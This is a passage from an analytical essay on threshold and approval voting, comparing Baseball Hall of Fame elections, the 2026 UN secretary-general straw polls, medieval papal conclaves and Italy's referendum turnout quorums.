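| Base | Size | Schilling's share | Votes needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots mailed to voters | 409 | 69.7% | 307 |
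| Ballots cast (the actual rule) | 401 | 71.1% | 301 |
| Ballots with at least one name | 387 | 73.6% | 291 |
| All marks on all ballots | 2,365 | 12.1% | 1,774 |

The blank ballots lowered Schilling's share by 2.5 points, but he would still have been six votes short without them. (The requirement would then have been 291 votes, since 75 percent of 387 is 290.25, though Jaffe gives it as 290.) The blanks did move the shortstop Omar Vizquel below 50 percent, a mark that people watch, since his 197 votes were 49.1 percent of all ballots and 50.9 percent of those with a name on them.

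With a 75 percent threshold, a player needs three votes to offset each ballot that omits him. Schilling's 285 votes were enough to offset 95 ballots without his name, but there were 116. A writer who doesn't vote therefore hurts a player's chances less than one who returns a blank ballot. Ballou, a columnist quoted by Awful Announcing, planned not to send in a ballot in 2019 because he didn't want to vote for the relief pitcher Mariano Rivera but also didn't want to spoil a unanimous result. He ended up voting for Rivera, who was on all 425 ballots.

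### Waiting a year

If nobody reaches 75 percent, the Hall holds the next election a year later. The writers elected Biggio in 2015. Beltrán had 46.5 percent in 2023, 57.1 in 2024 and 70.3 in 2025, 19 votes short, according to AP's *Carlos Beltrán and Andruw Jones elected to baseball’s Hall of Fame* (2026).

Jaffe reports that 20 of 21 candidates who had reached Schilling's 2020 level of 70 percent, with time left on the ballot, got in the following year. Schilling, whose political posts had offended many voters, was an exception and gained only about a point. Jaffe also notes that everyone who had ever reached 50 percent eventually got in, except Gil Hodges and players still on the ballot in 2021. They got in through either the writers or one of the small committees that reconsider older players. So in the long run, approval from half the writers has usually been enough.

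Nellie Fox also missed by two votes in 1985, his last year on the ballot, and a committee did not elect him until 12 years later.

According to the Baseball Hall of Fame's *BBWAA Voting Rules History*, in some years between 1946 and 1968 the writers held a runoff among the top 20 or 30 players if the first ballot elected nobody. They held runoffs in 1946, 1949, 1964 and 1967, and the 1946 runoff also elected nobody. The Hall has not used runoffs since 1969.

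A player named on fewer than 5 percent of ballots is normally dropped from the writers' ballot for good. In 1984 the BBWAA asked the Hall's board to restore Ken Boyer, Curt Flood and Ron Santo, who had all been dropped this way, and the board agreed.

### Yes or no on each player

If the ballot had no cap, a vote for Biggio would not affect anyone else's election, because the number of votes needed would be the same however many names the writer marked. The election would amount to a separate referendum on each player.

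Two players can both be elected to the Hall of Fame, so the main objection to approval voting in Fargo, that marking your second choice can defeat your first, doesn't apply. Writers who care only about whether each player deserves election have no reason to vote dishonestly. But a writer who wants a small class of new members, whoever is in it, might mark only one of two deserving players.

With the cap, a player's result can depend on who else is on the ballot. Suppose 100 writers vote and 80 of them think a player belongs in the Hall. If 30 of the 80 have ten other names they like better, he gets 50 votes and fails. If a few of those other players had not been on the ballot, he would have had 80 votes and won, even though the writers' opinion of him was the same.

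A full ballot also gives writers a reason to vote strategically. In 2014 Maddux received 126 more votes than he needed, so a writer who thought 11 candidates deserved election could have left him off without preventing his election and voted for Biggio instead. But if 127 of Maddux's voters had done this, he would have missed election.

The cap's effect depends on how many writers reach it. Jaffe gives the figures through 2021, and BBWAA (2026) gives the last two rows.

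| Year | Average names per ballot | Voters who used all ten places | Players elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6.6 | 22% | 0 |
| 2014 | 8.4 | 50% | 3 |
| 2015 | 8.4 | 51% | 4 |
| 2016 | 8.0 | 41.6% | 2 |
| 2017 | 8.2 | 45.2% | 3 |
| 2018 | 8.5 | 50.0% | 4 |
| 2019 | 8.0 | 42.8% | 4 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 20.5% | 2 |
| 2021 | 5.9 | 14.5% | 0 |
| 2025 | 6.8 | 24.9% | 3 |
| 2026 | 5.8 | 20.9% | 2 |

These percentages set an upper limit on the cap's effect, since some people who used all ten places had no eleventh name in mind. In 2026 about 89 ballots were full. Utley was 68 votes short, so the cap kept him out only if at least three-quarters of those 89 writers left him off for lack of room, which is hard to believe. In 2014 about 285 ballots were full and Biggio was two votes short. The Hardball Times' *The Hall's broken relic* (2014) found three published ballots from the year before that had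 ten names without his, but could not establish whether those writers would have added him if they had room. I think the cap probably delayed Biggio's election by a year, though the totals can't prove it.

The cap may also have ended the candidacy of Rafael Palmeiro, who received 25 votes in 2014 and needed 29 to stay on the ballot. Half the voters that year had no places left on their ballots.

But the cap was not the main reason so few players got in. The staff of Baseball Prospectus (2014) held a mock election on the 2014 list, with the same ten-name limit, and elected seven players, including Barry Bonds and Roger Clemens with 95 percent each. In the real election, the writers gave those two about 35 percent each. Many writers refuse to vote for players linked to performance-enhancing drugs, and a longer ballot wouldn't change their minds.

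### Attempts to lift the cap

The ten-name limit dates from 1936. In December 2014 the BBWAA voted to recommend raising it to 12, after the Hall had indicated that it wouldn't accept an unlimited ballot, according to theScore's *HOF committee to consider allowing BBWAA to vote up to 12 candidates*. Two more places probably wouldn't matter much, according to NBC Sports' *BBWAA votes to recommend Hall of Fame ballot increases from 10 players*, because half the voters hadn't used all ten they had.

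The board kept the ten-player limit. Jayson Stark of ESPN (2015) reported that the writers' own study committee had found, for the first time, that more than half of voters were using all ten places. Hall spokesman Brad Horn defended the decision by saying that getting in should be difficult and that "there has to be a line drawn" (Fox Sports' *Baseball Hall of Fame nixes request to increase ballot size*).

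That is a weak argument for a cap, because the 75 percent threshold already makes election difficult. The cap adds difficulty only in years with many good candidates, and only for the players who happen to be eligible then. The Hardball Times offers a better defense, at least for the early years, when no one had settled what a Hall of Famer was and a limit forced writers to keep their standards high. It argues that the limit no longer serves this purpose, since voters now know whom they consider worthy.

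In Grossman and Laws (2021), Will Laws proposed a "binary ballot" on which writers would vote yes or no on every player, with no limit on the number of yes votes. This would turn the election into the set of separate referendums described above. It would also distinguish a no vote from a skipped question, although the Hall would still have to decide whether to count skipped questions in the base.

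Demand for more places has eased since the crowded years but hasn't disappeared. Petriello (2025), a first-time voter writing for MLB.com, used all ten places on a 2026 ballot that most people considered weak.

### Independence and empty results

Lackner and Maly (2022), in *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, compare 11 rules that use approval ballots to elect a variable number of candidates. They use the Hall of Fame as their example of a threshold rule. With n voters, such a rule elects every candidate whose approval score is greater than a threshold f(n). For a fixed percentage, f(n) is that percentage of n, rounded down.

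This formula requires more than 75 percent, while the Hall requires at least 75 percent. The two rules can differ only when the number of ballots is a multiple of four.

All 11 rules treat voters alike and candidates alike, never elect a candidate who scored lower than a loser, and elect or reject candidates with equal scores together. They differ only in where they cut the list of candidates ranked by score. The threshold rule is the only one that satisfies independence, which means that whether a candidate wins depends only on which voters approve that candidate.

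The 2021 result shows what can happen under a rule without independence. Lackner and Maly define a variant that sets the threshold as a percentage of the highest score instead of a percentage of the voters. At 75 percent, the threshold would have been 213.75 votes. Schilling (285), Bonds (248) and Clemens (247) would have won, and Scott Rolen (212) would have fallen two votes short. After the vote, Schilling asked the Hall to take him off the next ballot. Without him in 2021, and with the other votes unchanged, the threshold would have dropped to 186, and Rolen and Vizquel would have won too. Under rules that cut the list at a gap between scores, as proposals for the Hugo Awards do, a candidate's result also depends on the other candidates' scores.

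The variant always elects somebody, but the ordinary threshold rule may elect nobody, an outcome that is hard to avoid under independence. If 285 approvals out of 401 are too few for Schilling, they are too few for anyone, and every candidate could get 285 or fewer. An independent rule that treats candidates alike can rule out an empty result only if its threshold is so low that it rejects almost no one.

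The threshold rule also fails a test that Lackner and Maly call stability, which requires that a rule not separate candidates with nearly equal scores. Because voters' judgment is imperfect, a difference of two votes in 571 is almost no evidence of which player was better. This matters less at the Hall than in a single election, because a player who just misses usually gets another chance.

### Choosing the number

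The Hall apparently had no particular reason for choosing 75 percent. Joe Posnanski, a baseball writer, concludes that its founders wanted a high bar and that 75 percent seemed high. Applying other thresholds to the same three ballots gives these numbers of winners:

| Threshold | 2014 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 60% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 1 | 2 |
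| 75% (actual) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The lower rows are more reliable than the upper ones. If the threshold had always been 50 percent, most of the players waiting on these ballots would have been elected years earlier, and writers might have been stricter about whom they voted for.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues study which options a society should accept when it can accept all, some or none of them, a problem they call collective consent. They prove that a rule is a threshold rule exactly when it satisfies independence, treats voters alike, treats candidates alike if every voter values them equally, and never rejects a candidate because of an additional approval.

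The proof doesn't determine what the threshold should be. Dong and colleagues say that this depends on the application, and that 90 percent may be right in some settings and 40 percent in others. One consideration is what happens when nobody qualifies. The Hall can set a high threshold because a year without inductees does it little harm, but a post such as UN secretary-general needs exactly one holder.

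The threshold also determines how much power a minority has. In 2021, any 101 of the 401 voters could have kept out every player by approving none of them. Dong and colleagues cite a result by the economist Hervé Moulin that explains why this power leads to years in which no one is elected. If a rule must always accept something, it can let a quarter of the voters block at most a quarter of the options.

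They also point out that approval scores can't distinguish scattered disapproval from a bloc's strong shared objection. To protect such blocs, they propose the disapproval veto core, which lets a group with a fraction s of the voters block an option if none of its members approve it and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of all the options to it. Smaller groups must therefore prefer a larger share of the options.

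In 2021, 153 ballots (38 percent) did not include Bonds. Under this rule, those writers could have blocked him together if they had all preferred the same 16 or more of the 25 players to him. A group of 20 percent would have needed 21 such players. The 75 percent threshold blocked him without comparing him with the other players.

The veto core protects minorities but doesn't guarantee that an accepted option has broad support. Dong and colleagues therefore favor a modified version, the approval-weighted veto core, in which a group's power to block an option depends on how much approval that option has. This version protects minorities and also requires majority approval. Both versions require information about how voters compare the options as well as which ones they approve, so the Hall couldn't apply either to its present ballots.

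## The 2026 choice of a UN secretary-general: nine approvals and no veto

Unlike the Hall of Fame, the United Nations can't wait a year when no candidate qualifies. António Guterres's second term as secretary-general ends on December 31, 2026. As of December 4, after ten rounds of voting, the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. One candidate had more than enough approvals, but two countries with veto power opposed her.

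The Security Council recommends a candidate for secretary-general to the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The Assembly makes the appointment and has always accepted the person recommended. The Council has five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. To be recommended, a candidate needs at least nine of the 15 members to vote in favor and no permanent member to vote against.

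### How the straw polls work

Before voting formally, the Council holds straw polls, which are informal secret votes to show which candidates could pass. Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026) describes this year's rules. Each member gets one sheet per candidate and marks it "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". Members may encourage as many candidates as they like, so each member's sheets together form an approval ballot with two ways of not approving. A candidate's approval score is the number of sheets marked "encouraged".

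An elected member's "discouraged" and "no opinion" votes have the same effect, since neither counts toward the nine approvals needed. A permanent member's votes differ, because only "discouraged" signals a possible veto. In the last poll of 2016, Guterres received 13 "encouraged" votes and two "no opinion" votes, one of them from a permanent member, and the Council recommended him the next day.

A candidate needs nine approvals however many members vote, so staying away has the same effect as approving no one. The requirement is therefore an approval quorum of 60 percent of those entitled to vote. When all 15 members vote, it is equivalent to an approval threshold of 60 percent.

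The polls grew out of a deadlock in 1981, recounted in Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026). China vetoed Kurt Waldheim's bid for a third term, and the United States vetoed his rival, Salim Ahmed Salim. Sixteen formal ballots between October 27 and November 17 produced no winner. Olara Otunnu, Uganda's ambassador, persuaded both men to step aside. To test for vetoes, he gave the permanent members a blue list of nine new names and had them mark those they would discourage. He then gave all 15 members a white list, a plain approval ballot on which they marked those they would encourage. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar proved acceptable, and the Council recommended him on December 11. Otunnu is a candidate in 2026.

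In 2006 the Council still listed all the candidates on one sheet. It switched to separate sheets in 2016 because the pattern of marks on a full list could reveal which country had filled it in. Separate sheets also hide which candidates share supporters, information that the St. Louis ballots showed.

In the early polls all members use the same kind of ballot. Later the permanent members get red ballots, so that possible vetoes can be seen. In 2016 the Council's president held up each ballot during the count so that every voter could see it, while two tellers chosen by lot looked on. The president then shredded all the ballots, so nobody can audit the count.

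The Council doesn't publish its straw poll results. Denmark, Greece and Latvia wanted to, but several other members refused. Each nominating government learns its own candidate's totals and the highest and lowest scores in the field, without names. The figures leak anyway, as they did in 2016, but not always accurately. Donaldson (2026), writing for the campaign group 1 for 8 Billion, credited the front-runner with no discouragements in the seventh poll, while Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reported four. Four must be right, because Donaldson's next summary reports that the front-runner's discouragements fell to three.

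### Ten polls

The table gives the leaked totals for the four leading candidates, with encouragements first and discouragements second. Any remaining votes out of 15 were "no opinion". Where members used red sheets, the number in brackets shows how many discouragements came from permanent members.

| Poll | Rebeca Grynspan | Lana Nusseibeh | Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett | Rafael Grossi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
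| July 30 | 10–1 | | 9–2 | 7–2 |
| August 21 | 7–4 | | 8–3 | 7–6 |
| September 18 | 9–5 | | 8–6 | 5–8 |
| September 29 | 10–3 | | 8–6 | 8–7 |
| October 7 | 9–6 | | 5–9 | 6–7 |
| October 16 (red) | 9–5 (2) | | 8–6 (2) | 8–6 (2) |
| October 30 | 11–4 | 7–6 | 8–6 | 9–4 |
| November 5 | 12–3 | 7–6 | 8–5 | 9–4 |
| November 20 (red) | 10–4 (2) | 7–6 (3) | 6–6 (2) | 8–6 (3) |
| November 30 (red) | 11–4 (2) | 8–5 (1) | 8–5 (2) | 7–8 (3) |

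Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica, runs the UN's trade and development body. Nusseibeh is an Emirati diplomat who entered the race on October 21. Rodrigues Birkett is Guyana's ambassador to the UN, and Grossi, an Argentine, heads the International Atomic Energy Agency. The November 30 figures come from ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), but some other accounts give Rodrigues Birkett seven discouragements instead of five.

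By comparison, Ban Ki-moon needed four polls in 2006 and Guterres needed six in 2016.

### Enough approvals, but a veto

Grynspan reached nine approvals in nine of the ten polls. Grossi did so twice, Rodrigues Birkett once, and nobody else did. If nine approvals had been the only condition and the candidate with the highest score among those who met it had won, Grynspan would have been chosen on July 30, ahead of Rodrigues Birkett.

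The veto stopped her. In all three polls with red sheets, two permanent members discouraged her and three encouraged her. In the tenth poll, the elected members favored her by eight to two.

Nusseibeh is one approval short of nine, and one permanent member is against her. If that member changed its mark from "discouraged" to "encouraged", she would meet both conditions. Grynspan has three more approvals but needs two countries to change their minds. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that most diplomats were now focused on these two. At least four members must have encouraged both, since Grynspan's 11 approvals and Nusseibeh's 8 came from only 15 voters.

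The permanent members were no harder to please than the elected members. On October 16, when the permanent members first used red sheets, they marked 20 of their 35 sheets "discouraged" and the elected members marked 40 of their 70, which is 57 percent for both groups. But the other members cannot outvote a permanent member. Even if each of the five accepted four candidates in five, independently of the others, all five would accept only about a third of the candidates (0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.33). On October 16, at least two permanent members opposed each of the seven candidates.

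Polls without red sheets show little about vetoes. Unless a candidate receives more than ten discouragements, such a poll cannot prove that a permanent member objects, because all the discouragements could have come from the ten elected members. Grynspan's best result, 12 to 3 on November 5, came from a poll of this kind. Fifteen days later, the red sheets showed that two permanent members were still against her.

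Xinhua reports that the Council went back to unmarked sheets on October 30 because a new candidate, Nusseibeh, had entered. Her first result therefore did not include a count of vetoes against her, and members learned nothing new about vetoes against the other candidates.

### No fixed fallback

The UN Charter requires a secretary-general but doesn't provide for a deadlock. A 2016 procedural paper by the UN Secretariat suggested that members suspend the meeting and consult if a candidate failed the formal vote, or if two or more candidates each got at least nine votes and no veto. In the second case, the candidate with the most votes wouldn't automatically win.

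*Power, Process and Participation* lists the precedents for a vacancy. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in 1961, U Thant became acting secretary-general. In 1966 Thant agreed to a short extension of his term while a second term was undecided. In 1950, when the Council could not agree, the General Assembly voted 46 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to extend Trygve Lie's term by three years without a Council recommendation. The Soviet Union called this illegal. The Council could also ask for more candidates and hold more polls.

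After the ninth poll, diplomats told Reuters that the UN might be left without a leader (*Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN chief in poll*, The Straits Times, 2026). After the tenth, the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that all 15 members wanted a decision that year but might have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats speculated that an under-secretary-general could serve as caretaker. María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador, who had three encouragements, withdrew on December 1, leaving seven candidates.

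### When an approval ends the search

In Fargo, a voter deciding whether to mark a second candidate had to consider which other candidate that mark might defeat. A Council member has to consider what happens if nobody wins, since there will be another round, perhaps with new names. A member that prefers another round to a tolerable candidate has a reason to withhold approval.

Suppose a member values its favorite at 10, a tolerable candidate T at 6, and everyone else at 0. Suppose also that no other candidate is about to pass. The member's approval of T then matters only if exactly eight others approve T and no permanent member objects. In that case, approving T is worth 6 to the member, and withholding approval is worth

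v = Σ p<sub>j</sub>u<sub>j</sub> − c

where p<sub>j</sub> is the chance that candidate j is chosen in the end, u<sub>j</sub> is how much the member values that result, and c is the cost of the delay. The member should approve T only if v is less than 6.

Suppose delay lowers the member's payoff by 1, and the member thinks that if it waits, its favorite has a 70 percent chance, T has 10 percent, and somebody worse has 20 percent. Then v = 7 + 0.6 − 1 = 6.6, and the member should withhold approval. If the chances are 50, 20 and 30 percent, v = 5 + 1.2 − 1 = 5.2, and it should approve. The member values T at 6 in both cases. Weber's formula for an ordinary approval ballot compares T with whichever rival might tie with T, but here the member compares T with the value of waiting.

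A whole council can get stuck in this way. Suppose eight members value candidate A at 10 and B at 0, the other seven value B at 10 and A at 0, and all 15 value a compromise candidate, C, at 6. Another round lowers each member's payoff by 0.5. If each side believes it has a 70 percent chance that the other will give in, waiting is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, which is more than 6, so nobody approves C. A gets eight approvals, B seven and C none, although all 15 members would accept C. At least one side must be too optimistic, because the two chances add up to 140 percent. If both sides put their chances at 50 percent, waiting is worth 4.5 and C gets 15 approvals.

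Without the requirement of nine, A would win at once with eight approvals, and the seven others couldn't prevent it even if they all approved C. The threshold protects those seven, since any seven of the 15 members can block a candidate by withholding approval. It also makes deadlock possible.

The threshold also weakens the objection, repeated in FairVote's *Voting method debates go way back*, that approving a second candidate can defeat a majority's first choice. Eight of the Council's 15 members are a majority, but a candidate needs nine approvals to win. By approving C, A's supporters give up the chance that a ninth member will join them, but they don't give up a victory they already had.

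Vetoes on both sides should make a compromise easier in this example. If A and B each have a permanent member among their supporters, neither can win by gaining votes, so waiting is worth much less unless one side expects to persuade the other to drop its veto or hopes for a new candidate. In 1981 the mutual vetoes ended when both men stepped aside for a third. In 2026 no candidate has yet become the compromise, as C does in the example, because at least one permanent member has opposed each candidate in every poll with red sheets.

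US officials told the Associated Press in October that none of the candidates was ideal from the Trump administration's perspective, though they had not ruled out supporting one (*Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*, ABC News, 2026). Waltz and Russia's ambassador both said new candidates were possible. Two soon appeared, Nusseibeh in October and then Feridun Sinirlioğlu of Turkey, who first appeared on the ballot on November 5. Members that waited got a wider choice, which may encourage them to wait again.

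The leaked totals fit this reasoning loosely. On July 30 members marked 43 percent of all sheets "encouraged" (45 of 105). By October 7 the share had fallen to 30 percent (31 of 105), while "no opinion" sheets fell from 36 to 7. On November 30, a month before the deadline, the "encouraged" share was back up to 38 percent (46 of 120). If members had grown more reluctant to delay, the share would recover this way, but a change in the field would have the same effect. Members may also have learned more about the candidates. Straw polls don't bind anyone, so a member can mark "encouraged" as a courtesy or withhold it without risk.

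A permanent member also has reason to hold out because it can ask for something in return for its consent. In 1996 a permanent member, widely believed to be France, voted to discourage Kofi Annan in round after round until he had everyone's support in the eighth. According to Security Council Report, the general understanding is that France gave way after a promise of a senior UN post.

### Popes before 1621

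For more than three centuries, cardinals electing a pope faced the same combination of conditions: repeated votes, a single winner and a required level of support. In each round, a cardinal could name several people he would accept, and if nobody appeared on two-thirds of the ballots, the cardinals voted again. *Catholic Popes elected via Approval Voting 1294-1621*, a page by advocates of such ballots, counts 41 popes elected this way.

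The two-thirds rule predates the ballot. The Church adopted it in 1179 after many disputed elections, according to Marginal Revolution's *Electing a Pope* (2005). Just after his election in 1458, Pius II held that a decision by two-thirds of the cardinals was surely the work of the Holy Ghost.

Another argument for two-thirds is arithmetical. If 20 of 30 cardinals elect a pope, a rival also needs 20 votes, so even with all ten opponents behind him he must win over at least half of the pope's supporters. A simple majority of 16 gives much less protection, since a rival could win with the 14 opponents and two defectors.

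This argument assumes that each cardinal supports one person at a time. With approval ballots, two candidates can have 20 approvals each in the same round if ten cardinals name both, and nobody has to change sides. The same difficulty arises in the Council, where Grynspan and Grossi both had nine approvals or more on October 30.

A two-thirds majority is hard to reach when the voters are split. After Clement IV died at Viterbo in late 1268, 19 cardinals met there, almost evenly divided between a pro-imperial and a pro-French party (History News Network). Thirteen had to agree on a pope. For the first year they went home between votes. Late in 1269 they let themselves be locked in a palace, but they still didn't choose a pope until September 1271, when they elected Gregory X, almost three years after the vacancy began.

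Gregory responded in 1274 by requiring that cardinals be shut in together and given less food as time went on, which raised c in the formula above. A later pope suspended the rule, and the next long vacancy lasted from 1292 to 1294, when the cardinals settled on a hermit, who became Celestine V. Celestine restored the rule in 1294, and the period of approval ballots is usually dated from then. In *Electing Popes*, Colomer and McLean (1998) explain the medieval reforms as a series of rational responses to political problems, but add that accidents such as Celestine's unusual preferences affected their form.

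Approval ballots did not end delays. The vacancy after Clement V's death in 1314 lasted more than two years, while the 1503 conclave that chose Julius II elected him within a day. These cases can't isolate the effect of the ballot, because the rules for locking cardinals in, the number of factions and the pressure from kings also varied.

The usefulness of an approval ballot depends partly on what voters think voting is for. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer distinguish two views of medieval elections. In one, the right answer is the will of God, and voting combines many unreliable perceptions of it into a more reliable one. In the other, voting combines interests. A cardinal who holds the first view has no reason to leave out a worthy second name, because it adds information. For a cardinal who holds the second, each extra name is a concession, which he should withhold as long as waiting looks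 better.

In 1621, Gregory XV required each cardinal to write one name on a secret ballot. The reform was meant mainly to end open voting, which had exposed cardinals to pressure from faction leaders and Catholic monarchs. Allowing several names on one ballot would have weakened secrecy, because an unusual combination can identify the voter. The Security Council adopted separate sheets in 2016 for the same reason. It is less clear whether anyone in 1621 objected to multiple approvals in themselves.

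Part of the old flexibility survived in a step called the accessus. After each count, a cardinal could also vote for another candidate who already had some votes, and officials added these votes to the first ones. Pius X abolished the step in 1904. The change to one name did not make elections reliably quick, and the conclave of 1740 took six months.

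## Italy's referendums: a minimum turnout

In an Italian referendum, staying away can hurt a proposal more than voting against it, whereas in the Security Council, a member that stays away has the same effect as one that approves nobody.

Article 75 of Italy's constitution lets 500,000 voters or five regional councils demand a vote on repealing a law. The repeal takes effect only if a majority of those eligible vote and a majority of the valid votes favor it, according to the text in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*. The turnout condition is a participation quorum. If either condition fails, the law stays in force. The rule still applied in November 2026, when Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026) described abstention as a deliberate political strategy.

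In Italy's referendums, voters answer yes or no to each question separately. Approval voters also judge each candidate separately, so a quorum creates similar incentives. The main difference is that an approval ballot has no "no" box.

### June 2025

On June 8 and 9, 2025, Italians voted on five questions. Four concerned labor law, and the fifth would have halved the ten years of legal residence that non-EU adults need to apply for citizenship (University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship*). Yes won 88.93 percent on unfair dismissal, 87.54 percent on layoffs in small businesses and 88.97 percent on temporary contracts, according to Italy News' *No quorum reached in June 2025 referendum*. Il Sole 24 Ore reported 65 percent yes on the citizenship question before counting had finished.

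All five referendums failed because turnout was 30.6 percent, below the required minimum. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's coalition had openly supported abstention (AP News, *Italy's referendum on citizenship and job protections fails because of low turnout*, 2025).

Il Sole 24 Ore counts 51,303,216 eligible voters, so the quorum was 25,651,609. About 14 million people voted in Italy. The eligible total includes 5.3 million voters living abroad. If none of them had voted, turnout among eligible voters in Italy would have needed to be 55.8 percent to meet the quorum. An outdated voter roll would also change the quorum, and an audit of the ballots would not detect the error.

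Opponents had stayed home before, in 2005, when the Vatican and the Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain from votes on stem cell research and fertility treatment. Only about a quarter of the electorate took part. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, call this the clearest case of strategic abstention. They report that every repeal referendum held from 1997 to 2009 failed because turnout was too low, at 30 percent or lower each time, but Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, list 49.6 percent for 1999.

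The table combines Herrera and Mattozzi's figures with those for 2025. The last column is turnout multiplied by the yes share, which slightly overstates support because some ballots were blank or spoiled. The 2025 rows leave out yes votes from abroad.

| Year | Question | Turnout | Yes among valid votes | Yes as a share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Hunting | 43.4% | 92.2% | 40% |
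| 1991 | Preference votes for candidates | 62.5% | 95.6% | 60% |
| 1999 | Proportional seats in parliament | 49.6% | 91.5% | 45% |
| 2005 | Stem cell research | 25.6% | 88% | 23% |
| 2025 | Unfair dismissal | 30.6% | 88.9% | 24% |
| 2025 | Citizenship | 30.6% | 65% | 18% |

Only the 1991 repeal passed. In 1999, about 45 percent of the electorate voted yes and 4 percent voted no. If another 1 percent had voted no, turnout would have been above half and the repeal would have passed.

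The 2025 totals don't show that the boycott changed the result. Reaching the quorum would have taken about 11.6 million more voters than took part in Italy. If all of those extra voters had voted no, the repeal on dismissals would have lost by about 13.1 million votes to 12.5 million. Nobody knows how many of the people who stayed home opposed the repeals and how many were not interested.

Constitutional referendums have no quorum, so opponents have to vote to defeat a proposal. In March 2026 Italians rejected Meloni's reform of the judiciary, with a little over 53 percent voting no. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026) gives turnout as 58.9 percent, and Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) gives it as 55.7 percent. The higher turnout fits the argument about incentives, but it is weak evidence because this was one vote on a different subject, which may have interested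 people more.

### Why opponents stay home

Suppose 100 people are eligible to vote, of whom 35 support a measure, 20 oppose it, and 45 won't vote. The rules require at least 50 people to vote. An approval quorum would instead require a minimum number of yes votes, say 30.

| Who votes | Yes | No | Participation quorum of 50 | Approval quorum of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 35 | 20 | passes | passes |
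| Six opponents stay home | 35 | 14 | fails, with 49 voters | passes |
| All opponents stay home | 35 | 0 | fails, with 35 voters | passes |
| Six supporters stay home | 29 | 20 | fails, with 49 voters | fails, with 29 yes votes |

Under the participation quorum, the measure passes if all 55 voters turn out and fails if six opponents stay home. Under Italy's wording, five would be enough, because 50 voters out of 100 are not a majority.

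Maniquet and Morelli analyze whether a single opponent should vote. A no vote stops the measure if turnout has already met the quorum and yes is exactly one vote ahead, because the measure fails on a tie. It lets the measure pass if turnout is exactly one voter short of the quorum and yes is ahead by more than one vote. In the example, suppose an opponent expects 35 supporters and 19 other opponents to vote, with the actual numbers varying randomly around those averages. Under the Poisson distribution that Maniquet and Morelli use, a no vote has about a 0.4 percent chance of stopping the measure and about a 4 percent chance of letting it pass, so the opponent should stay home.

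If every opponent stays home, the measure passes only if its supporters meet the quorum alone. A 50 percent participation quorum then works like a 50 percent approval quorum, and the 45 people who don't care in effect count as opponents.

Boycotts also weaken the secret ballot. In 2025 almost nine in ten voters on the labor questions chose yes, so a neighbor who saw someone go to the polls could guess how that person voted. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, warn that this can expose voters to social and political pressure.

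An approval quorum removes opponents' reason to stay home. It counts only yes votes, so a no vote can never help the measure pass.

Oregon shows how often the problem can arise. In 1997 the state began requiring 50 percent turnout for local property tax measures. In 2008 voters lifted the rule for May and November elections. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a League of Oregon Cities study which found that 141 of 1,117 measures from 1997 to 2005 failed because of the quorum. Half of the 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted no to meet the quorum.

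### What turnout quorums are for

The argument for a turnout quorum is that a few motivated people should not be able to change the law for everyone. In Italy, 500,000 signatures, about 1 percent of the electorate, can force a vote. Without a quorum, the 2025 citizenship proposal would have passed with yes votes from about 18 percent of the electorate.

*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) collects the arguments of the rule's defenders. One is that a referendum loses legitimacy if citizens aren't interested in it. Another is that without a quorum "an activated minority can defeat a position held by the majority of citizens", as Kobach puts it. Some also defend quorums as protection for minorities, for example when a vote concerns sovereignty or the rights of a linguistic group.

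Maniquet and Morelli also argue that the people who propose a reform have had time to work out what they would gain from it, while others may be indifferent only because they haven't looked into it.

A defender could also say that the number of yes votes doesn't show how many people took part. If 26 people in an electorate of 100 vote yes and 24 vote no, half have taken part and the proposal has won. Under an approval quorum of 30, that proposal would fail, but one with 30 yes votes and no other votes would pass.

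These arguments assume that people who stay home are uninterested. If some stay home to defeat the measure, low turnout does not show a lack of interest, and the quorum may reduce the participation it was meant to ensure.

### Evidence that quorums lower turnout

Herrera and Mattozzi study the effect on campaigns rather than on individual voters. In their model, a party that favors a reform and a party that opposes it each decide how much to spend on getting their supporters to vote. Neither knows how many people are on its side, and every division of the electorate is equally likely. In the example in the table, winning is worth 4 units to each party.

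| Participation quorum | Opponents' spending | Reformers' spending | Expected turnout | Chance the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a 25 percent quorum, the opponents stop campaigning and hope that turnout falls short. The reformers spend enough to bring out 62 percent of their own supporters. Those voters meet the quorum alone if the reform's supporters make up more than about 41 percent of the electorate, which happens 59 percent of the time, so the reform is more likely to pass than it would be without a quorum.

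At 40 percent, expected turnout is below the quorum, although it would have been 50 percent without one. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. They calculate that, in this example, a country hoping for 40 percent turnout should set the quorum at only 12 percent, so that opponents still find it worth campaigning whenever interest is high.

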